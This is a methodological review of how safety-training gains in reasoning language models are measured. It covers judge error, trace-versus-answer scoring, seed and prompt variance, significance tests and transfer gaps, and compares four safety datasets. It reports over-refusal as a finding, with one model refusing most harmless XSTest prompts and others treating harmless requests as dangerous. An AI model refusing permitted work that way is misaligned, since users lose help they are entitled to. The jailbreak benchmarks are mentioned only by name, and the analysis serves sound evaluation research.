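Crayton tested the two-condition case on questions about invented films, cities and scientists. The automatic scorer looked accurate overall, with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.916. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% depending on the wording of the follow-up prompt, though each figure came from a small sample. An apparent 9.3-point difference between two wordings fell to 2.3 points when another model relabelled the same responses. The smaller figure may be wrong too, because the reference labels came from that model rather than from people.

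The measured gain in safety can differ by a factor of two depending on the judge. Kim and colleagues scored the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 before and after SafeChain training, using two versions of Llama Guard.

| Test set | Gain by Llama Guard 3 | Gain by Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 21 points (53% → 74%) | 10 points (73% → 83%) |
| XSTest, harmful prompts | 7.5 points (75% → 82.5%) | 4 points (82.5% → 86.5%) |

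The gains on the two sets differ by 13.5 points under one judge and by 6 points under the other. Without human labels, we cannot tell which judge is closer to the truth.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses 6,642 human labels for responses by four models under several attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Accuracy also varied with the attack, the model and the subject of the request. HarmBench's judge correctly classified about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to undisguised requests, and about 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. But people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The figures therefore describe accuracy on difficult cases, not overall accuracy. Taking a majority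 vote among judges does not solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

Estimating a judge's error rates once and applying the same correction everywhere can make a comparison between models less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind. A different method, with separate labelled samples for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. For a transfer gap, it is safest to have people label a sample from each of the four conditions.

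### Traces and answers

A judge can read the answer, the reasoning trace or both. Jiang and colleagues had Llama Guard label the answer and the trace separately for R1 and its distilled versions.

| Trace and answer | StrongREJECT | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 41.1% | 49.0% |
| Unsafe trace, safe answer | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| Safe trace, unsafe answer | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Both unsafe | 34.8% | 36.5% |

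On answers alone, 63.5% of responses were safe on StrongREJECT and 57.1% on WildJailbreak. The order reverses when both the reasoning and the answer must be safe, with 41.1% on StrongREJECT and 49.0% on WildJailbreak. Two papers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which test set was harder, even with the same responses and the same judge.

Whether to score the trace or the answer depends on how the model is used. R1 shows its traces, so a harmful method in the trace reaches the user even if the model then refuses. When the trace is hidden, the answer matters most to the user, but the trace may still show why the model refused or whether it recognised a test. The trace labels are also less certain, because Jiang and colleagues had checked Llama Guard on responses but not on traces alone, and a trace may describe a harm only to reject it.

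The trace also affects the answer. When the team forced the 7-billion-parameter model to leave its trace empty, its safe rate on StrongREJECT rose from 36.4% to 99.7% without any training.

A trace can contain nothing harmful and still be wrong about the risk. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, use the term superficial safety alignment for safe answers that rest on a faulty assessment of the danger. They wrote a benchmark of 2,000 prompts, each with a note explaining its actual risks, to test for three faults:

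- The model treats harmless content as dangerous because it appears beside something harmful. In one example, the user asks how to launder drug money and also how to ship restricted goods legally, and the model dismisses both questions as criminal.
- The model notices an obvious risk and misses a subtler one in the same prompt.
- The model misses a subtle risk altogether, and its answer merely happens to be safe.

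The team drew five responses to each prompt from each of 19 reasoning models. Besides Safe@1 and Safe@5, they reported Think@1, the share of reasoning traces that identify the risks correctly, and Think@5, the share of prompts for which all five traces do. GPT-4o was the judge, and it agreed with the majority vote of five human experts on 93.7% of 2,000 responses from one model.

| Model | Safe@1 | Safe@5 | Think@1 | Think@5 |
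|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.6% | 88.9% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.5% | 91.3% | 34.0% | 11.3% |
| R1 distilled, 7 billion parameters | 66.6% | 52.1% | 8.7% | 1.2% |

R1 had the best Think@1 of all 19 models. It did worst on prompts with several risks, where 20.8% of its traces were correct, compared with 67.5% on prompts with one subtle risk.

These numbers don't show how common the problem is in ordinary use, because the team kept a prompt only if at least three of five reasoning models, including R1, had already shown one of the faults on it. Think@1 is also strict. A trace fails if the model identifies the money laundering but misjudges the shipping question, even though it was right to refuse to help with the laundering and did so for the right reason.

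Still, a gap of more than 50 points between safe answers and correct traces is a reason for caution about whether safety training carries over to unfamiliar prompts. Zheng and colleagues suspect that models memorise features of the harmful prompts in their safety training and refuse whatever looks similar. They did not test this explanation directly, but they found that models with higher Think@1 tended to give safer answers. Larger models did better on both measures, so size may explain some of the link.

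Safety training improved answers more than traces in the smallest model trained, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on STAR-1, its Safe@1, which scores answers, rose from 41.1% to 80.5%, while its Think@1, which scores traces, rose from 5.9% to 17.3%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct traces rose from 54.8% to 67.0% on prompts with a subtle risk but fell from 56.4% to 51.2% on prompts that mixed harmful and harmless content, because the model had become more likely to treat the harmless part as dangerous.

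## How to tell whether one method is better

Two safety methods can get different scores when neither is better, for four reasons: judge error, and chance in the choice of test prompts, in the responses the model writes, and in the training run. The training seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the examples, so a run with another seed gives a different model.

Suppose a developer trains a model m times with different seeds, then tests every version on the same n prompts, with K responses to each. The variance of the average safe rate is roughly:

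variance = V_prompt / n + V_seed / m + V_response / (n × m × K)

V_prompt measures how much the chance of a safe response differs between prompts, V_seed how much the overall rate differs between seeds, and V_response how random a single response is. The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. Judge bias isn't in the formula because extra prompts, seeds and responses don't reduce it.

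Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time, with V_prompt = 0.06, V_response = 0.03 and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between training seeds. With one seed and one response to each of 200 prompts, the standard error is 3.7 points. Using 2,000 prompts lowers it only to 3.1 points, while keeping the 200 prompts and training with five seeds lowers it to 2.3.

The common statistical methods each account for some of these sources and ignore the rest:

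| Method | Prompts | Responses | Training seed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial or Wilson interval | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Clustered standard error | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| McNemar's test, paired bootstrap | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| t-test across seeds | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mixed-effects model | Yes | Yes | If the data include several seeds | No |
| Correction from human labels | No | No | No | Yes |

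### The uncertainty of one safe rate

If a model gives one response to each of n prompts and a share p are safe, the binomial standard error is:

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 90 of 100 responses are safe, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 84.1% to 95.9%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh prompts, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

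This interval fails near 100%, where safety-trained models often score. If all 100 responses are safe, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as though the test had ruled out any failure. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Wilson interval gives 82.6% to 94.5% for 90 safe responses out of 100, and 96.3% to 100% for 100 out of 100. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities directly and is usually a little wider. For 90 safe responses, it gives 82.4% to 95.1%.

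The "true rate" needs a definition. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary set of similar questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly these questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all questions like them. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* points out. Claims about safety training are nearly always about generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy still covers only similar questions, so an interval from English jailbreak prompts applies to other English jailbreak prompts from the same source, but not to prompts in Swahili.

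### Several responses to each prompt

Researchers often draw several responses to each prompt, and it is tempting to count them all as separate observations. With 100 prompts and five responses each, the binomial formula with n = 500 gives a standard error of 1.3 points at a 90% safe rate. That is right only if the five responses to a prompt are unrelated. If the model is always safe on 90 prompts and never on the other 10, the extra 400 responses added no information and the standard error is still 3 points. In general:

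SE = √(p(1 − p) / (n × K)) × √(1 + (K − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. At ρ = 0.5 the standard error is 2.3 points. A simple way to account for this correlation is to average the K labels for each prompt, then compute the standard error from the n averages.

Prompts can form clusters too. Miller reanalysed Anthropic models' results on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 once the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage. On a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in several languages, the standard error nearly doubled. Tests of safety training have the same structure whenever researchers translate one set of harmful requests or disguise each request in several ways. For instance, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues,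 2026) used a version of HarmBench's human-written jailbreaks with 1,212 prompts, which combine only 300 requests with 91 templates.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases by resampling whole questions, so all versions of a question are included or left out together. It also cites an estimate that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

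Extra responses to each question reduce the variance, but they can't remove the part that comes from the choice of questions. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly, four responses per question halve the variance compared with one, but no number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of the randomness, since this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the variance between questions.

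### Two methods on the same prompts

When two models answer the same prompts, the prompts they both pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the ones where they differ. Suppose researchers train one starting model with methods A and B and test both versions on 200 prompts:

| | B safe | B unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe | 155 | 5 |
| A unsafe | 17 | 23 |

A is safe on 80% of prompts and B on 86%. They disagree on 22 prompts, and B is the safe one on 17 of those. If the methods were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would have a probability of 0.017. This probability is called the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05.

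The standard error of the difference also comes from the disagreements. If b prompts favour A and c favour B:

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an interval from 1.5 to 10.5 points in B's favour. Treating the two rates as coming from separate sets of prompts would give a standard error of 3.7 points and an interval from −1.3 to 13.3, which includes zero. The paired error is smaller because pairing removes the variation in prompt difficulty that both models share. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance, and it should be especially useful in safety training research, where both methods usually start from the same model.

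McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no label per model and prompt. The paired bootstrap also works for averages over several responses, or for scores on a scale. In the bootstrap, a program draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps both models' results for each prompt it draws and computes the difference between the models' average results. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the 95% confidence interval. If the prompts are clustered, the program should draw whole clusters rather than single prompts.

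Tan, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Think Before You Code*, used both methods. They asked six models to write code and added an instruction to rename a variable with an offensive word, then tested a prompt that made the model check for harmful content before coding. They used McNemar's test for yes-or-no outcomes, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for graded scores, and 10,000 paired bootstrap resamples for the intervals. They trained no models, so they had no variation between training seeds to account for, but clustering was still a concern because one benchmark had 164 tasks with five offensive words each. If the tests treated these 820 items as independent, they probably overstated the precision.

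### How many prompts it takes

A test can easily be too small to find a difference that matters. For one response per prompt, Miller's sample-size formula becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

δ is the difference to detect and d is the share of prompts on which the two models differ. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a difference of 5 points, such as 85% against 90%:

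| Prompts on which the models differ | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 307 |
| 15% | 464 |
| 22% | 683 |

The last row is what we would expect if the two models' failures were unrelated, so pairing would gain nothing.

Few safety tests are this large. If two methods disagree on 15% of prompts, JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 points, and the 250 WildJailbreak prompts that several teams have used are enough to detect about 7. A paper that reports "no significant difference" on 100 prompts could easily have missed a 5-point loss. When writing more prompts is impractical, sampling more responses to each prompt helps. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one response per question to ten cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

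Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, calculated a sample size in advance, which is still unusual. They aimed to detect an effect equivalent to about 7 percentage points near a 90% rate, which required 197 questions per benchmark. That number is suitable for comparing one rate with a fixed value, but comparing two independent samples would require 393 questions in each. The team treated 197 as a minimum and did not claim it was enough for every comparison.

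### Many comparisons

When a paper compares five methods on eight benchmarks, some differences may look significant by luck. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests with no real differences, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on, and never lets a corrected value fall below the one before it. With four invented p-values:

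| Raw p-value | Bonferroni | Holm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.015 | 0.060 | 0.045 |
| 0.020 | 0.080 | 0.045 |
| 0.300 | 1.000 | 0.300 |

One result remains significant under the Bonferroni correction and three under Holm's. Tan and colleagues applied Holm's correction to 288 comparisons, and 258 remained significant. Encarnación and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. This is less strict than limiting the chance of any false positive.

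The result of correcting for multiple tests depends on which tests the researcher counts. Someone who tries eight benchmarks and reports the best three has run eight tests. Encarnación and colleagues listed their main tests, corrected for those together, and labelled the others exploratory.

### Counting wins

Some papers summarise a large table by counting wins, as Tomar and colleagues do for UnsafeChain. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2026) report in *Safety Game* that their method for choosing among candidate answers had the best balance of safety and helpfulness in 14 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

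The sign test measures how likely such a count would be by chance. If a method has a single rival of equal quality, each comparison is a coin toss, and a split of 14 to 6 or more uneven has a probability of 0.115. Against several rivals, an average method would win less than half the time, so 14 first places would be stronger evidence that the method is better. But the sign test ignores the size of each win, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as one of 30.

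The more serious problem is that the tosses are not independent. The 20 combinations came from only four datasets. In studies of training, one trained model also supplies the scores on every benchmark, so a lucky seed can win all of them. If the outcomes of any two of k comparisons have correlation ρ, the variance of the number of wins is:

variance = (k / 4) × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

For 20 comparisons (k = 20) with no correlation between them (ρ = 0), the standard deviation is 2.2 wins, so 14 wins is 1.8 standard deviations above the expected 10. If ρ = 0.3, the standard deviation is 5.8 wins, and 14 wins is 0.7 standard deviations above 10. Twenty comparisons with that much correlation provide about as much information as three independent ones, and even three wins out of three would give a p-value of 0.25.

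### How much the training seed matters

The analysis so far treats the two trained models as fixed, so its intervals describe only those models. A claim that one training method is better than another is about all the models each method might produce.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a model's safety can vary with the random seed used in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each combination, and saved a copy after each of five passes through the data. They gave every copy the same 440 harmful instructions and measured the share it carried out. That share varied most for the Llama model after four passes on one dataset, ranging from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

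The prompts were identical, so they can't explain the 9-point range. Randomness in the responses may explain some of it. But with 440 prompts, that randomness should produce a standard deviation of at most 2 points, and five scores would then typically span less than 5 points. The 9-point range was also the widest the team found. Their fine-tuning reduced safety instead of increasing it, so the range for safety training could be different. Still, many papers report improvements smaller than 9 points from a single run. Fraser and colleagues say that researchers usually run such experiments once because of the cost.

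Chang and colleagues compared the seed with other sources of variation. They took 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, three pretrained on each of 25 datasets, and gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds. The pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the resulting 150 models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety training seed for 19%. The 19% figure is uncertain, with an interval from 11% to 37%, and the seed changed only the order of the training examples.

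The safety training seed had much less effect than the pretraining run on which prompts made a model fail. Failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two models that shared a pretraining run, and 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that differed in safety training seed, but in only 27% of pairs that differed in pretraining run. Results from several seeds on one starting model are therefore weak evidence of what the same safety training would do to another starting model, even one that its developer built in the same way.

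### What three seeds can show

Researchers who do repeat their training most often seem to use three or four seeds. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, trained a safety classifier, the kind of model that serves as a judge, in three sizes with three seeds each. They compared the average F1 score of each size with that of an existing classifier, using a t-test:

t = (mean over seeds − baseline) / (s / √m)

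Here s is the standard deviation between seeds. With three seeds, t has to exceed 4.30 for significance, compared with 1.96 in a large sample, because three values give a poor estimate of s. The gains were 1.21, 1.76 and 0.96 points, with t between 12 and 16. The raw p-values were 0.0062, 0.0041 and 0.0050. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by three to get 0.0123 and raises the other two to the same value.

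The test treats the baseline's score as fixed. This is reasonable if the question is whether more training improved that particular classifier, since Liu and colleagues started from its weights. If the question is whether one method is better in general, the baseline's seed also matters. If the baseline varied as much across seeds as the new method did, then with only one baseline run, every t would be half as large and the corrected p-value would rise from 0.012 to 0.048. The test also doesn't account for variation from the choice of prompts, because all the runs used the same ones.

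*HARC* (2026) has the same imbalance, with three seeds for its own safety training method and one for most competing methods. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) uses one seed for its main experiments on Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model. In one of these, adding training data near the boundary between harmful and harmless requests lowered refusals of harmful prompts from 91.9% to 87.7%. With 1,539 prompts, the standard error of that drop is at most about 1.1 points if the two models' results are positively correlated, so the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. But with only one seed, we can't tell whether random variation between training runs does.

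Three seeds per method are enough to confirm a difference much larger than the spread between seeds. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3.9 points, which is about what a 9-point range over five seeds implies, two methods with three seeds each would have to differ by about 9 points to reach significance in a t-test. A standard deviation estimated from three seeds is also very rough. If seed scores are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

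Without that assumption, a comparison of three seeds against three can't reach p < 0.05. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. Three seeds can also miss occasional failures. If a fifth of a method's training runs go wrong, there is a 51% chance that all three seeds will look fine.

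With more runs, it quickly becomes easier to tell a real difference from chance. *SafeEvo* (2026) compares training on a selected part of a model with training on random parts of the same width. On Llama, the worst of four runs with the selected part had an attack success rate of 8.81%, while the best of 18 random ones had 11.32%. If the selection made no difference, the chance of all four selected runs beating all 18 random ones would be 1 in 7,315. *SafeEvo* also reports a paired bootstrap over its 159 test prompts, so it accounts for variation across both prompts and seeds, though in separate calculations.

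### Transfer is a difference of differences

A method can do better on every test without carrying over any better to prompts unlike those it was trained on. The transfer gap is the gain on P minus the gain on Q. Each gain is the difference between two safe rates, so the gap's standard error depends on all four rates.

The variance of each gain is the variance of the rate after training, plus the variance of the rate before, minus twice their covariance. The paired formula already does this. If P and Q have separate prompts, chance in the choice of one set is independent of chance in the other, so the two variances add:

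SE of gap = √(SE of gain on P² + SE of gain on Q²)

Here is an invented example with 200 prompts in each set:

| | Became safe | Became unsafe | Gain | SE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 27 | 7 | 10 points | 2.8 | 4.5 to 15.5 |
| Q | 22 | 12 | 5 points | 2.9 | −0.7 to 10.7 |
| Gap | | | 5 points | 4.0 | −2.9 to 12.9 |

The gain on P is significant and the gain on Q is not, but the difference between the two gains is well within chance, so the results don't show that the training worked in distribution and failed to transfer. They are consistent with both full transfer and no transfer. When the two gains have similar standard errors, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times as large, so detecting a given difference takes about twice as many prompts in each set as detecting a gain of the same size. Detecting a 5-point difference when 15% of labels change takes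 roughly 900 prompts in each set.

Seeds add another term. A seed that makes the model more cautious everywhere raises both gains equally and cancels out of the gap. What remains is the variation between seeds in the gap itself, so researchers should calculate the gap separately for each seed. If it has standard deviation s over m seeds:

SE of gap = √(SE of gain on P² + SE of gain on Q² + s²/m)

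The first two terms use each prompt's gain, averaged over the seeds. The formula slightly overstates the error because s already includes some randomness from the responses. If three seeds give gaps of 4, 9 and 14 points, the average is 9, s is 5, and a t interval from the seeds alone runs from −3.4 to 21.4. That interval does not yet account for the choice of prompts.

Comparing how well two methods transfer is simpler than it looks. If both begin from the same model, its rates cancel, and the difference between their transfer gaps is:

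(A on P − B on P) − (A on Q − B on Q)

The starting rates still matter when interpreting a difference between methods. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) compared training data that shared a solution method with the test problems to data that shared their topic. Their result is the difference between the two gains over the starting model, and they warn that it can be positive even if both kinds of training do harm. For one of five models, training on the same topic did lower accuracy, by 6.3 points on average. They also state that their bootstrap intervals leave out variation between training seeds, and they report each seed's result separately. The advantage of sharing a solution method appeared in all 15 combinations of model and seed.

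### Prompts and benchmarks as random effects

A mixed-effects model can estimate the gains and the gap in one calculation. It has fixed effects, which are the quantities of interest, and random effects, which describe how much results vary between prompts or benchmarks. For transfer it could be:

log-odds of a safe response = β₀ + β₁ × trained + β₂ × OOD + β₃ × trained × OOD + u_prompt + v_benchmark + w_benchmark × trained

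"Trained" is 1 after safety training and 0 before, and "OOD" is 1 for out-of-distribution prompts and 0 for others. β₁ is the gain on P. β₃ is the difference of differences, which is negative if the gain is smaller on out-of-distribution prompts than on P. The term u accounts for differences in difficulty between prompts, v does the same for benchmarks, and w accounts for differences in the gain between benchmarks. With several training runs, another term can account for differences between seeds.

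Encarnación and colleagues fitted models of this type, with a random effect for each prompt, to 4,812 answers from ChatGPT. They tested whether turning on web search had a different effect on the website than through OpenAI's programming interface, which is also a difference of differences. The UK's AI Security Institute has released a Bayesian framework for such layered data, and says that current practice often overlooks the layers. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that mixed models estimated generalized accuracy more precisely than simple averages. However, mixed models require extra assumptions about how difficulty varies.

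Measuring gains in log-odds instead of percentage points can change the conclusion. A rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 88% to 95% are both gains of about 1 in log-odds, but the first is 23 percentage points and the second is 7. The transfer gap is therefore 16 points, but there is almost no gap in log-odds. Log-odds partly allow for the ceiling at 100%, while percentage points measure how many more responses became safe. Researchers should choose one scale before seeing the results, or report both.

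The term w matters most for claims about unfamiliar prompts in general. Suppose a method gains 20, 12, 3 and 5 points on four OOD benchmarks, each with a standard error of 3. The average gain is 10 points, with an interval from 7 to 13 if the claim is only about these four benchmarks. If they represent all the OOD benchmarks researchers might have chosen, the error also includes the spread between their gains, and the interval widens to between −2 and 22.

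More prompts from the same four benchmarks would hardly narrow the second interval. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows this for rankings of AI agents. Part of the error in a model's average score comes from how much its relative performance varies between benchmarks, and only adding benchmarks can reduce that part. The paper projects that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the ranking's reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

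## Three safety datasets compared

Training the same models on different datasets can help show what makes safety training carry over. SafeChain, STAR-1 and UnsafeChain are public datasets for supervised fine-tuning. The SafeChain team kept prompts that a reasoning model already handled safely. The STAR-1 team kept 1,000 examples that closely followed a written policy. Tomar and colleagues, who made UnsafeChain, looked for prompts that drew unsafe responses and had a stronger model write safe ones. They then trained three models on each dataset and compared the results.

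### Building the datasets

| Dataset | Items | Source of the prompts | Writer of the responses | Rule for keeping an item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeChain | 40,000 | WildJailbreak | R1-70B | All five sampled responses are safe |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 18 public datasets | DeepSeek-R1, with a policy in its prompt | Top marks on three criteria, then balance |
| UnsafeChain | 13,604 | Six datasets, mainly WildJailbreak | GPT-4.1 | A smaller model's response was unsafe or wrong |
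| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 | Two public safety datasets | DeepSeek-R1, with an instruction to refuse | The response is a clear refusal |

For SafeChain, Jiang and colleagues took 12,500 prompts from each of four parts of WildJailbreak: plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests in the style of a jailbreak. R1-70B wrote five responses to each prompt, and Llama Guard labelled them. The team kept a prompt only if all five responses were safe, then picked one of the five at random. This removed 31% of the plain harmful prompts and 26% of the disguised ones, but only 12% of the harmless ones. So the prompts most likely to draw an unsafe response tended to drop out, and 55% of the final dataset consists of harmless requests. (Tomar and colleagues describe SafeChain as containing only harmful instructions, which is a mistake.)

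To build STAR-1, Wang, Tu and colleagues removed duplicates from a set of harmful prompts, which left 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy. The team wrote a policy for each category, with an objective and rules on how to respond. DeepSeek-R1 then received each prompt with its policy and wrote a reasoning trace and an answer. GPT-4o scored each result out of 10 on safety, use of the relevant rules, and soundness of reasoning. Only 2,368 items got full marks on all three.

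To cut these to 1,000, the team repeatedly removed the item with the highest discard score:

discard score = share of items from the same source × share of items in the same category

An item scores zero unless its source and its category both have above-average shares of the remaining items. An item whose source accounts for 30% of the remaining items and whose category accounts for 20% scores 0.06. This reduces the number of items with the most common combinations of source and category without removing those with rare ones.

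UnsafeChain's training set has 10,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and 213 from StrongREJECT. It also has 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, 774 programming tasks from MBPP, 617 factual questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, an older collection for training helpful and harmless assistants. The distilled 8-billion-parameter R1 answered the prompts, and Llama Guard checked the responses. For each unsafe response, GPT-4.1 wrote a new trace and answer, which Llama Guard also checked.

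Tomar and colleagues call prompts that fail this first check "hard prompts", but not every item in the dataset is one. They count 126 unsafe StrongREJECT examples among the 213. On a mathematics problem, failure presumably means a wrong answer rather than an unsafe one.

The UnsafeChain paper also says that its dataset teaches a model to recover from unsafe responses, which seems too strong. The instruction printed in the paper for GPT-4.1 includes the user's prompt but not the unsafe response, and a training item consists of a prompt, a trace and a safe answer. The model is therefore trained on good responses to difficult prompts, but not on responses that start badly and then correct course.

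Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a fourth dataset in *RealSafe-R1* by combining 10,000 plain harmful requests with 5,000 jailbreak prompts. They told DeepSeek-R1 to look for risks while reasoning and to refuse clearly if it found an obvious one, then deleted any response without an explicit refusal. The dataset has no harmless prompts.

### The teams' own results

Jiang and colleagues reported moderate gains from SafeChain. After training, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model had a safe rate of 53.4% on StrongREJECT and 61.2% on WildJailbreak. Their main claim was that SafeChain training did little harm to the model's reasoning ability. As a control, they trained the same model on the same prompts with GPT-3.5's safe answers, which have no long reasoning trace. This raised the safe rates to 95.2% and 96.8%, but the model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3%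 to 14.5%, compared with 39.6% after SafeChain training.

The main result for STAR-1 is larger. In the version Wang, Tu and colleagues published at AAAI in March 2026, the average safe rate across four benchmarks rose by about 40 points, and average reasoning accuracy fell by 1.1 points. The safety gain ranged from 54.5 points for the smallest of five distilled models to 27.7 for the largest, which was safer to begin with. On WildJailbreak, the average gain was 35.4 points.

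Zhang, Zeng and colleagues scored responses on StrongREJECT's scale, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a fully harmful response. RealSafe-R1 training lowered a 32-billion-parameter model's score from 0.61 to 0.10 on persuasive rewordings, and from 0.73 to 0.27 against an attack that keeps revising its prompts. Against the same revising attack, SafeChain training lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score only from 0.71 to 0.68, while RealSafe-R1 training lowered it to 0.25. But the 8-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model fully refused 35.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 0.4% for the SafeChain model. The 7-billion-parameter RealSafe-R1 model refused 88.8%, which is hard to call a success however it handles harmful prompts.

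The UnsafeChain abstract reports 21 wins in 36 settings over the earlier datasets.

### The head-to-head test

Tomar and colleagues used distilled R1 models with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each one on SafeChain, STAR-1, the full UnsafeChain and two UnsafeChain subsets of 1,000 items. One subset was a random sample. The other, called the selected subset, contained only examples that were unsafe or wrong before correction: all 126 from StrongREJECT, 25 each from four other sources, and 774 from WildJailbreak.

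Every run passed through its dataset twice and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. These matrices changed only the query and value projections of the attention mechanism. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.00001.

The team tested on five benchmarks that had supplied UnsafeChain's training prompts (WildJailbreak, StrongREJECT, GSM8K, MBPP and TruthfulQA) and six that they classed as out-of-distribution (OOD). The OOD benchmarks were WildChat, JailbreakBench, 96 general prompts rated for alignment and coherence, the mathematics test MATH-500, the programming test HumanEval, and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The OOD label is doubtful for multiple-choice TruthfulQA, since UnsafeChain's training set includes 617 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions in their open-ended form.

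These are the safe rates, in percent, on the four safety benchmarks:

| Model and training data | StrongREJECT (in-distribution) | WildJailbreak (in-distribution) | JailbreakBench (OOD) | WildChat (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B**, starting model | 31.6 | 64.8 | 53.0 | 95.0 |
| SafeChain | 42.5 | 68.0 | 59.0 | 95.5 |
| STAR-1 | 48.0 | 67.6 | 57.7 | 95.5 |
| UnsafeChain, random 1,000 | 35.0 | 65.6 | 56.0 | 96.5 |
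| UnsafeChain, selected 1,000 | 44.0 | 73.6 | 59.7 | 95.0 |
| UnsafeChain, full | 49.0 | 77.2 | 59.7 | 94.5 |
| **7B**, starting model | 31.9 | 60.8 | 52.0 | 95.5 |
| SafeChain | 26.5 | 62.4 | 54.3 | 95.0 |
| STAR-1 | 31.0 | 65.2 | 54.7 | 95.5 |
| UnsafeChain, random 1,000 | 26.0 | 61.6 | 52.7 | 96.0 |
| UnsafeChain, selected 1,000 | 30.0 | 62.0 | 51.3 | 96.0 |
| UnsafeChain, full | 58.0 | 74.8 | 52.3 | 97.5 |
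| **1.5B**, starting model | 9.0 | 38.4 | 1.0 | 95.0 |
| SafeChain | 13.0 | 50.8 | 51.0 | 95.0 |
| STAR-1 | 4.0 | 36.4 | 50.0 | 92.0 |
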